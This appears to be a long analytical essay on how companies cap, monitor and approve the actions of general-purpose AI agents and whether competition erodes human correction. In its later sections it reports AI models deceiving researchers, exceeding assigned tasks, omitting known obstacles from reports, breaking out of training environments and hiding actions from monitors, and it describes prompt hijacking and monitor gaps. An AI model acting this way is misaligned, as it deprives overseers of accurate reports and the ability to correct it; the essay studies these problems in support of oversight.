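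Raising the cap from 100 actions to 101 adds hardly any risk, but after enough such increases an agent may be able to do something that no short sequence of actions could achieve, such as win a stranger's trust over several weeks. Osogami proposes requiring new evidence at each length, which would slow the growth of autonomy, as he intends.

Actions are harder to count when several agents work together. Osogami would extend the cap to the whole network of actions when agents pass work to one another, but he has no solution for agents that end up collaborating by chance. He also suggests that an agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit, but then the cap depends on the agent's corrigibility. A gateway could instead count calls to outside services.

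### Measuring side effects

Earlier researchers tried to measure harm more directly. In the 2010s, they began designing penalties for agents that changed their surroundings more than their task required. Osogami describes two main approaches. One penalizes an agent for making states of the world unreachable, as a robot does when it breaks a vase on its way across a room. The other, called attainable utility, penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals.

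In a simple form of the second approach, the penalty for an action *a* is

|*V*₁(*a*) − *V*₁(nothing)| + |*V*₂(*a*) − *V*₂(nothing)| + …

where *V*₁(*a*) is how well the agent could still achieve the first of these other goals after taking the action, and *V*₁(nothing) is how well it could achieve that goal if it had done nothing.

Suppose the other goals are to reprint last year's invoices, issue a refund and produce a sales report, and that the agent would score 1 on each if it did nothing. Deleting the old billing table would change the scores to 0, 0.4 and 1, for a penalty of 1.6. Archiving the table instead would change them to 0.9, 1 and 1, for a penalty of 0.1. The agent would therefore prefer to archive the table, even though nobody told it that the table mattered.

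The formula uses absolute values, so it also penalizes an agent for becoming more capable. If the agent would score 0.5 on a goal now and 1 after taking an administrator's password, the penalty for taking the password is 0.5. This is useful for keeping the agent correctable, because an agent that avoids gaining power is easier to stop.

But these measures are useful only if someone can calculate the scores. They worked in small artificial settings, such as a grid of squares with a few objects on it, where a program could observe everything. Osogami wrote in 2025 that they were still confined to relatively simple environments, and that there had been little research on settings an agent can only partly observe. A company's coding agent cannot work out how an email to a supplier changes what anyone can later achieve.

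A cruder version works well inside a single database. Software can run a script on a copy, count the rows that would change and refuse to change more than 100 without approval. For proposed changes to live code, meelod recommends that reviewers look at the exact differences, the test results and the permissions involved, because a vague assurance that a person has looked at the change is of little use. These checks measure side effects only where someone thought to compare, so a row count would miss a message that the script also sends to every customer.

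### Whether monitoring can stop an irreversible action

All these limits leave gaps, which companies usually try to fill by monitoring their agents and intervening when something looks wrong. Nagaraj and Lee modeled mathematically how much this can achieve. Their August 2026 draft is preliminary, presents only their own views and uses illustrative numbers. It is mainly about the danger of many agents failing together because they share an AI model, but one chapter covers monitoring.

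In the model, an agent that has gone wrong drifts toward a limit, such as a cap on borrowing. Monitors check it at intervals and can pull it back if they detect the problem and react before it reaches the limit. In one example, a trading agent would reach its borrowing limit in 20 seconds. Monitors that check every tenth of a second need about 3.5 seconds to detect a problem with confidence, so they catch it easily. By the same formula, monitors that check every 30 seconds would need more than 17 minutes.

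Nagaraj and Lee treat irreversible events differently. These include a completed payment, a leaked dataset and a deleted production database. They assume that such an event takes no time at all, so nothing can happen between its start and the point of no return. They also assume that its rate, Λ, depends only on which actions are available to the agent, and that monitoring and intervention don't affect it. The probability of at least one such event in a period of length *T* is then

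1 − e^(−Λ*T*)

If the rate is 0.01 a month, the probability over a year is about 11 percent, however many monitors the company has. If the company removes enough of the agent's dangerous permissions to halve the rate, the probability falls to about 6 percent. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention, meaning changes to what the agent is able to do, can reduce this risk.

They acknowledge how much their conclusion depends on their assumptions. If monitoring can't affect the rate, it can't affect a probability that depends only on the rate. Their simulation doesn't test the claim either, because it draws the time of the event independently of what the monitors do.

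Nagaraj and Lee also explain that the claim doesn't hold when an action takes some time to become final, because monitors then have a chance to stop it. A company can create that time with a settlement delay, a confirmation step or a process in stages. They count such delays as prevention, because the delays change the action itself. A mail server that holds every outgoing message for ten minutes would be one example. But the delay is useful only if someone or something checks the messages during those ten minutes, so this kind of prevention needs monitoring too.

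For general-purpose agents, the assumption that intervention doesn't affect the rate is the harder one to accept, because it leaves out the simplest intervention, switching the agent off. Suppose a malicious web page hijacks an agent at ten in the evening, and from then on the agent leaks the customer database at a rate of 0.1 an hour. If it runs until eight in the morning, the probability of a leak is about 63 percent. If a monitor notices the hijacking and stops the agent after half an hour, the probability is about 5 percent. The monitor only has to notice that the agent is behaving strangely, not predict when the leak would happen.

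Nagaraj and Lee reply to a version of this objection. They argue that a halt helps only if it comes before the event, and that the controller learns of the event only when it happens. This is true of events without warning signs, but an agent that leaks a database often does other things first, such as opening files unrelated to its task. In their own model, monitors can see what an agent attempts before a gate blocks it, and the warning signs would appear in those attempts.

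The claim does hold for a single irreversible action that an agent takes without warning, which monitoring can't rule out. A company that can't accept a 5 percent chance of a leak should remove the agent's access to the database or its ability to send data out. Nagaraj and Lee point out that companies with high stakes often do this already. Trading desks block oversized orders at the gateway instead of looking for them afterward, and software platforms take away a coding agent's credentials for live systems.

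### How far trading controls transfer

Phil Venables, who ran information security at Goldman Sachs and later at Google Cloud, has argued that the controls banks developed for automated trading transfer to AI agents. Some banks are taking a similar approach. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, JPMorganChase lists the practices it is adopting for agents. They include giving each agent only the access its task requires, constraining its activity, escalating higher-risk actions to someone with more authority, and building in circuit breakers and a human override. Traders would recognize nearly all of them. JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026) adds that testing an agent before release isn't enough and that controls must also operate at the point of execution. Knight Capital's position limit failed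 because it did not operate at that point.

meelod also starts from Knight and draws many of the same lessons, but warns that the analogy is dangerous to apply lazily. Agents differ from trading programs, in this account, in their generality, opacity and instability.

Opacity can make it hard to tell whether an agent did the right thing. Anyone can check a trade against its limits, but an agent can use every tool correctly while pursuing the wrong goal, and then give a plausible explanation for what it did. This is less of a problem for a gateway than for reviewers, because a gateway with a $5,000 budget blocks any payment that would exceed it, whatever the agent's explanation.

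Instability means that the system a company approved in March may not be the one running in June. The vendor may have updated the model, or someone may have added a tool. Trading systems increasingly have this problem too. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical hedge fund that retrains its trading model every month and uses another company's language model to interpret the news. If that company upgrades its model, the fund's results could change without setting off any alert, because no single part is broken. They note that trading controls limit what such a system may do but don't show whether how it makes decisions has changed since the fund tested it.

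Changes in an agent's behavior over time weaken tests much more than they weaken caps. A test run in March may not predict how the agent will behave in June, but a spending cap still holds then even if the agent has become reckless, as long as nobody has given it another way to pay.

Generality is the remaining difference. Trading controls transfer well when an agent's action passes through a choke point and software can add up the harm. Payments, purchases, database changes and computing costs fit this description, so Venables's case is strong for much of what companies use agents for, though it is weak for messages, freely written code and decisions about people. For those, meelod suggests treating finance as a source of questions, such as who owns each limit and which failures are unacceptable even if rare. These are good questions, but if nobody knows how to write a limit, asking who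 owns it won't produce one.

### General ability through narrow services

If limits don't fit general-purpose agents, people could instead build systems that limits do fit. Eric Drexler proposed a version of this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that a large collection of services could provide the same range of abilities as the single agent with broad goals of its own that most discussions of advanced AI had imagined. Each service would perform a bounded task with bounded resources and then stop. The collection could be general because it would include services that develop new services, and no single service would need to pursue long-term goals in the world.

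The overnight database job could work this way.

1. One service reads the structure of the old database, but not the customers' data, and writes a migration script.
2. A second runs the script on a copy and reports the test results. It has no network access.
3. A third can do only one thing to the live database, which is to run a script that has passed the tests, after making a backup.

Each service has a short list of actions, and the company can write measurable limits for each. A general-purpose model could power all three, because the limits apply to the tools and data each service can access, not to the model's knowledge.

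The division is a disadvantage when the job doesn't go as planned. Suppose some customers' records contain dates in an unexpected format. A general-purpose agent would see the problem in the records and adjust its script. The service that writes the script can't see the records, and the service that runs the script can't change it, so the job stops until a person helps. If a job has 50 steps and each has a 2 percent chance of needing something outside its service's bounds, the job will stop at least once on about 64 percent of nights. The company could widen the bounds a little after each stop, but after enough changes it would have a general-purpose agent again.

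Services with narrow limits can also be combined into a system with broad abilities. If the company adds a planning service that gives the others tasks, reads their results and decides what to do next, the services together can do nearly everything a single agent with all their permissions could do. The limits on each service still hold, but, as with the hundred payments, the company also needs limits on what the services do together.

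The harm from stopping an agent depends on how urgent its work is. Most work by general-purpose agents can wait for a person, so a company can use low caps, narrow services and checkers that refuse too much, all of which would be unworkable in domains where systems must act at machine speed.

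## Why people stop approving agents' actions when nothing is urgent

Whenever a low cap, a narrow service or a strict checker stops an agent, a person has to decide whether the agent may continue. The decision can wait if nothing is urgent, but agents can generate such decisions faster than people can deal with them.

### Twenty agents and one engineer

Suppose the software company runs 20 agents. Each asks for approval every 3 minutes, and an engineer needs 30 seconds to review a request. The agents send 400 requests an hour, which take 200 minutes to review, so the company needs about 3.3 people who do nothing else. If *N* agents each ask once every *m* minutes and a review takes *r* minutes, then

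reviewers needed = *N* × *r* / *m*

None of these requests has a deadline, so an engineer could take an hour over any one of them without harm. But the company doesn't have enough people to review every request before approving it.

If the company assigns one engineer to approve requests, she can answer 120 an hour, or 6 for each of its 20 agents. Each agent then works for 18 minutes of every hour and waits for the other 42, so the 20 agents do the work of 6. The company could hire more reviewers or run fewer agents, but it's much cheaper to change a setting so that the agents stop asking. Faster agents make that more tempting. If a new model does the same work in half the time, each agent asks every 90 seconds and the company needs 6.7 reviewers to keep up.

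Zach Maybury, chief technology officer of the betting company DraftKings, told a conference in June 2026 that "we will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops", referring to agents that deal directly with other agents (Oreskovic, 2026, *How to run a company*). At the same event, Diya Jolly of the accounting software firm Xero said that a company can let an agent do a lot on its own when the outcome has a clear answer, but that it's hard to take people out of decisions that involve judgment. Those decisions also take longer to review, so they use up reviewers' time fastest.

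### How Claude Code's users gave up approval

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy measured how often people stop approving actions. It used data from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish, and a sample of about a million single tool calls (uses of a tool by an agent) from customers who build agents on Anthropic's models.

At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop, and half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds.

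The customers' own agents showed a similar pattern. A person was involved in some way in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. The figures would be reversed if people saved their attention for difficult work. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The company with 20 agents has the same problem, but a single agent on a long task can also cause it.

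Most of the actions could probably have been undone. Anthropic classed only 0.8 percent of tool calls, such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible. If the software company's agents had the same share, about 3 of their 400 requests an hour would be for irreversible actions, and one engineer could study each carefully. But the company would first have to identify those requests, and a command often doesn't show whether its effects can be undone.

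Besides covering a single provider, these figures rely on classifications by Claude, which sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The figures for experienced users also come only from very heavy users. The approval data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged at least about five a day. Such people may have wanted more automation from the beginning, so the study doesn't show that experience is why they approve less.

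Later figures show the same pattern. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93 percent of permission prompts. By August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approved 97 percent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off, and 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of those rules covered any program in a language such as Python, so they allowed the agent to do nearly anything.

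On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and small-team plans. In this mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place.

1. The agent proposes an action, such as running a command.
2. The second model, called a classifier, blocks the action if it looks irreversible, destructive or aimed at something outside the user's own environment.
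3. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job, or it asks the user.
4. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

The company behind Cursor, another coding tool, has made a similar system the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading approval prompts carefully after seeing enough of them. Cursor's classifier blocks around 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted in only about 7 percent of chats.

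Neither company cites a deadline as its reason. Anthropic cites tired users and higher output. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes, though keen adopters may have been more productive anyway. Users once had to grow tired of the approval prompts and switch them off, but under the new default, someone who installs the tool today may never see most of them.

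### One dangerous command among routine ones

An approval rate of 97 percent doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who rejects every harmful request and nothing else will approve 99.9 percent. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. They clearly read plans more critically than single commands, but they may also find more to object to in a plan, since engineers can reasonably disagree about how to do a job.

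To test whether reviewers notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that did nothing if approved. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while the automated check blocked 937 of them (89 percent). Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

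Anthropic sells the product that did well in this test, and the setting was artificial. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it, and they may have trusted the researchers not to show them anything dangerous. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, accepts that an automated check works better than constant confirmations, but points out that it still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through.

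Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is less artificial but harder to interpret, because a model graded the harm, the two groups of users may have been doing different work, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

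Human reviewers did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Those who reviewed every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each.

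Several differences could explain why Yan's participants did four times as well as Anthropic's testers. They read plain descriptions instead of computer commands, and they made only 18 decisions, which left little time to get bored. More than a third of the actions were ones they might want to refuse, so they had reason to stay alert. In Anthropic's test, only one prompt in a whole session was dangerous. Real coding work is probably closer to Anthropic's test, both in how rarely danger appears and in how hard the prompts are to read.

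Yan's results also show that a good automated check can lose much of its value if the final decision goes to someone who tends to say yes. In another version of the experiment, a model checked the actions first and referred the doubtful ones to the user. It referred all seven cases of overreach, but users then approved nearly half of them, so this version blocked only 53.9 percent. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight.

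Reports of damage show how approval fails in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to judge. Some reports involved both. These reports can't show how often careful review prevents damage, because people rarely report damage that was prevented.

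### What one review is worth

A company can estimate whether a review is worth its cost. Let *h* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, and *q* the chance that the reviewer catches it. The value of the review is then

*h* × *L* × *q* − cost of the reviewer's time − cost of the delay

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and would cost the company $10,000. Without review, the expected loss is $10 per action. At the rates in Anthropic's test, human review saves $1.36 of that and the automated check saves $8.90. Thirty seconds of an engineer's time at $100 an hour costs $0.83.

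| Reviewer | Chance of catching the harm | Value before costs | Value after $0.83 of an engineer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester early in a session | 17% | $1.70 | $0.87 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | $1.36 | $0.53 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.50 | −$0.33 |
| Automated check | 89% | $8.90 | No engineer needed |

An engineer's review is thus worth a little at first, but costs more than it saves after she has clicked through 50 prompts. The delay can cancel even the average gain of $0.53 per review. When one engineer serves 20 agents, an agent waits 7 minutes for each answer. If an idle agent costs the company $5 an hour in lost work, that wait costs $0.58.

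More careful review doesn't solve the problem for ordinary actions. If the engineer spends ten minutes on each request, her time costs $16.67 per request, but she can save at most $10 even if she catches everything. The automated check also costs money, because it uses computing power and blocks some harmless actions. But even if it blocked 4 percent of actions, all by mistake, and each block wasted $5 of work, those mistakes would cost only $0.20 per action.

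Having a person review actions after the automated check gains little when an action could cost $10,000. In Anthropic's test, the check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. If the company used both, the engineer's review would save about 6 cents per action and cost 83 cents. If an action could cost a million dollars, her review would save about $5.70, so she should review such actions even though she'll miss most of what the check misses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

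The chance and size of the loss are invented here, and few companies know theirs. A company that underestimates either one will drop reviews it should have kept. The formula also applies to one action at a time, and an automated check lets a company take many more actions. With 20 agents, 400 requests an hour and one harmful request in 1,000, a harmful action gets past the average tester about every 3 hours and past the automated check about every 23 hours. If the company then expands to 160 agents because nobody has to review them, a harmful action gets past the automated check about every 3 hours.

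### Code review after a company doubled its output

The best evidence of what volume does to review inside a single company comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer gave the engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests they merged.

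The company had set the twelve-month target itself, and the schedule left plenty of time to review any one change. The engineers met the target in the tenth month. By then AI tools had written about 90 percent of the pull requests, and the company was producing 3.1 times as many as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 percent to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 percent to about 84 percent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 percent to about 21 percent, and most of the extra work went into approvals without comment.

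Together these figures show that engineers were reviewing more pull requests than before but not keeping up with the increase. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. The number with a human review rose from 89 to about 211, while the number without one rose from 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Engineers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same part of the code than a new feature. The lost reviews may have been catching little, or the damage may take longer to appear. The researchers warn that their measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. A mistake that happens once in 10,000 changes would barely affect the share reversed, but it could leak every customer's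 records.

This was one company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit how much of it employees could use, so others may change more slowly. Still, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes earlier research that found similar behavior in other software projects. In that work, many AI-written pull requests received no review, and when people did take part, they often directed the agent instead of independently checking its code.

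### Approval without understanding

Hiring enough reviewers wouldn't necessarily give the company much control. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, argues that companies and regulators often count on the person in the loop to keep a system safe without giving that person the means to do it. According to the report, effective oversight requires that people know what the system can do and how it fails, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over how it works, and can step in before a mistake becomes serious. Developers tend to provide buttons for stepping in but neglect the knowledge people need to decide when to press them.

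Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing coding agents on its own kind of research. In one task, an agent had to calculate how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead treated one fly as the whole group. By chance, this fly moved at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the mistake only when they reconstructed what the agent had done.

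A reviewer with 30 seconds who saw only the final numbers would have approved them. Reading the full record takes much longer. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Just reading those messages at 240 words a minute would take half an hour.

When oversight fails in this way, the person who clicked "approve" may still be blamed. Passi and Singh use the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a failure that others caused, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. An engineer who approved a harmful command after 300 harmless ones is in this position if her employer set the pace of approvals and the agent's developer wrote the unreadable approval prompt.

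The fieldwork covers a single laboratory, so it shows how oversight can fail but not how often. It also suggests that human oversight can work. The scientists caught the mistake because they had time to look and knew what a correct analysis should look like. To preserve oversight, Passi and Singh want developers to make agents' work easier to inspect, and employers to give reviewers time, training and the authority to halt an agent. Both changes would make reviews more valuable by helping reviewers catch more. But the changes asked of employers would also make each review more expensive, and many employers turned to agents partly to save such costs.

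### Whether supervision moved to plans and interruptions

Anthropic interprets its own data more optimistically. In its view, experienced users still supervise their agents, but they watch the work and step in when something goes wrong instead of approving every action. It argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advises governments not to require approval of every action.

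The arithmetic supports part of this argument. If each of the 20 agents presents a plan every four hours and an engineer spends five minutes on each plan, reviewing them takes 25 minutes an hour instead of 200. One person can do that and still have time to think about each plan. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people do think about them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that approval of single actions is already "showing strain" and lists alternatives, including review of plans, warnings before irreversible actions, and ways to redirect an agent during a task.

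However, a plan leaves out most of what can go wrong. An engineer might approve a plan to move the billing data, run the tests and remove unused tables. She couldn't know from the plan that the agent would count a table as unused because no program had read it for a month, even though the accountants need it every quarter. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. Plan reviews are good at catching a bad approach, but the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test were single steps that could occur under almost any plan.

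People can also decide in advance by writing rules, but Yan's experiment suggests that they avoid committing themselves. In a third version, participants set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money: always allow, never allow or "ask me". They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of its overreach, and this version blocked less overreach than either of the others. Yet participants felt about as much in control as those asked to approve every action.

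Anthropic's figures showing a rise in interruptions are averages over all experienced users, so they don't show whether the people who switched off approval are the ones who interrupt more. Common reasons for interrupting included supplying technical context or a correction (32 percent) and the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Some corrections may have prevented harm, but most of the listed reasons have more to do with getting the work done than with danger. Inside Anthropic, people intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so people may have needed to intervene less.

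People still control the direction of the work by reviewing plans and interrupting, but they now rely largely on another model to stop individual harmful commands. Auto mode may well prevent more damage than tired users did, but it makes agents less correctable in one respect, because fewer actions wait for a person's decision.

At Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, research agents run overnight in auto mode and have pull requests ready for engineers to review by morning. An engineer can still reject a pull request if the agent's mistakes are all in it. But if the agent deleted a dataset overnight, her review comes too late, and only the automated check could have prevented the deletion.

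## Whether the lack of deadlines weakens the pressure toward less correctable AI

The argument that general-purpose agents create less pressure to give up human correction starts from the consequences of delay. Nuro could make its agents wait for an engineer before they delete anything, and its research would finish a little later, while a Phalanx crew that waits may lose the ship.

### The case for weaker pressure

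Waiting rarely destroys the value of an agent's work. Suppose the overnight database job is worth $5,000 to the software company, and each hour of delay costs $20. If the agent waits seven hours for permission to delete the old table, the company loses $140, or about 3 percent of the job's value. If the engineer's answer has a 2 percent chance of preventing a $10,000 mistake, it is worth $200 on average, so the company should wait.

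The delay is often shorter than the wait, because an agent can do other work while it waits. If an answer takes *w* hours and the agent has *i* hours of work that doesn't depend on it, the job finishes *w* − *i* hours late, or on time if *i* is at least as large as *w*. With four hours of such work, the seven-hour wait delays the job by three hours and costs $60. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* says that the model, released in November 2026, can ask the user a question and carry on with everything the answer doesn't affect.

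Customers also have a reason to pay for control over their agents, since they bear the loss when an agent deletes the wrong database table. JPMorganChase, for example, wants a human override for its agents. A developer whose agents are easy to stop should find buyers, and nobody has to give up the ability to correct an agent to get the work done.

All this shows that a company can keep human approval, but it may choose not to. Many users of Claude Code switched off approval even though nothing forced them to. Still, the pressure on them came from the time and attention that approval took, and a company can reduce that pressure with better review tools, more staff or a later finish, whereas a ship's crew can't slow down an incoming missile.

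### Delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The companies that build the most capable models compete harder than most of their customers do, so they have more reason to cut corners on control. Even so, two of them repeatedly slowed down in 2026.

OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold, and that its new security standards had caused great cost and delay to its research. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

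Anthropic had security incidents of its own. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from the end of August, it said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again on September 20, when a model in training gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its training environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the replacement as an "offline world".

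OpenAI also canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help. In internal tests, the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. This is the best single piece of evidence for weaker pressure, because a leading developer held back a more autonomous model for being less obedient.

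The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had said that GPT-6.1 fell short on staying within its authorization and on reporting its work to users. The second problem may remain. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than the shelved GPT-6.1, which wasn't part of that comparison, but OpenAI didn't wait for a model more candid than the one already on sale.

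Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that this had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In the fall, Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted this, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also paused the general release of new frontier models.

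These delays show that slowing down was possible, and it didn't ruin either company. In November, Anthropic made a record-breaking stock market debut, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

The pauses are weaker evidence that developers will keep slowing down. Both of OpenAI's pauses in training lasted two weeks or less, and each followed an embarrassing incident. Developers also kept releasing products. OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in about the same week that it began its second pause. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading.

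Outsiders also have trouble checking what happened. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run. But its author believes the date moved, because Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. At OpenAI, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

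Not every rival slowed down, either. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Anthropic's proposals. The releases show that customers had alternatives, though they are little evidence of how carefully Google trains its models.

### How competition creates a deadline

A developer's deadline is competitive by the same test as a trader's, and OpenAI's account of its position fits that test. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI wrote in a November 30 essay that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that shared standards would protect more cautious developers.

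The deadline is measured in months. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means 90 days, the delays in training compare with a typical lead as follows.

| Delay | Length | Share of a 90-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 12% |
| OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack | 14 days | 16% |
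| Anthropic's postponed pretraining | At least 42 days | At least 47% |

The last column probably overstates what the companies lost, because much of their research went on during the delays.

A developer with months to spare has ample time to approve any one action. Small delays put it at a competitive disadvantage only when they add up. A two-week pause sets the developer back two weeks once, but if reviews slow research by 10 percent, it falls about 36 days behind in a year and another 36 the year after. A company might therefore be able to tolerate an occasional dramatic pause but not the routine checks that would make pauses unnecessary. OpenAI's new monitoring system is better evidence on this point than its pauses are, because the system imposes a recurring burden. OpenAI estimates that it uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

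Three older arguments explain how competition could wear away human control without any urgent deadline.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI agents would outcompete "tool" AIs, which answer questions and leave all action to people. Some people had proposed building only tools. Branwen reasoned that an agent is faster and cheaper than a tool because it doesn't wait for someone to carry out its advice. Agents also become better at thinking, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations are worth the effort. A company that insists on tools would therefore have slower products and, eventually, less intelligent ones.

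The spread of coding agents has largely confirmed the first reason. But neither reason requires an agent that resists correction. An agent can choose its own experiments inside a sandbox and still stop when someone tells it to. Eric Drexler's narrow services would also capture some of the benefit, since a service can plan and act within a bounded task. Branwen's argument is strong against requiring approval for each action, but much weaker against letting people interrupt the agent.

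Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher and coauthor of *ARCHES*, told a longer story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), in which no one ever faces a deadline of seconds. Companies begin to automate management. Those with automated managers make decisions faster and prefer to deal with one another, so they outgrow companies that keep people in charge. After some years, the automated firms produce goods mainly for one another, in ways that no person understands well enough to stop, and use up resources that people need to live. If one firm's owners pull out, another firm takes its place.

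Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that competition alone doesn't explain such an outcome. If each firm's AI did what its owners wanted, it would warn them of the danger, and they would pay a great deal to avoid it. In his view, the disaster also requires AI systems that fail their own users. If he is right, making individual systems honest and obedient is most of what is needed to prevent it. Critch thinks well-behaved systems could still produce a harmful economy unless firms or governments coordinate.

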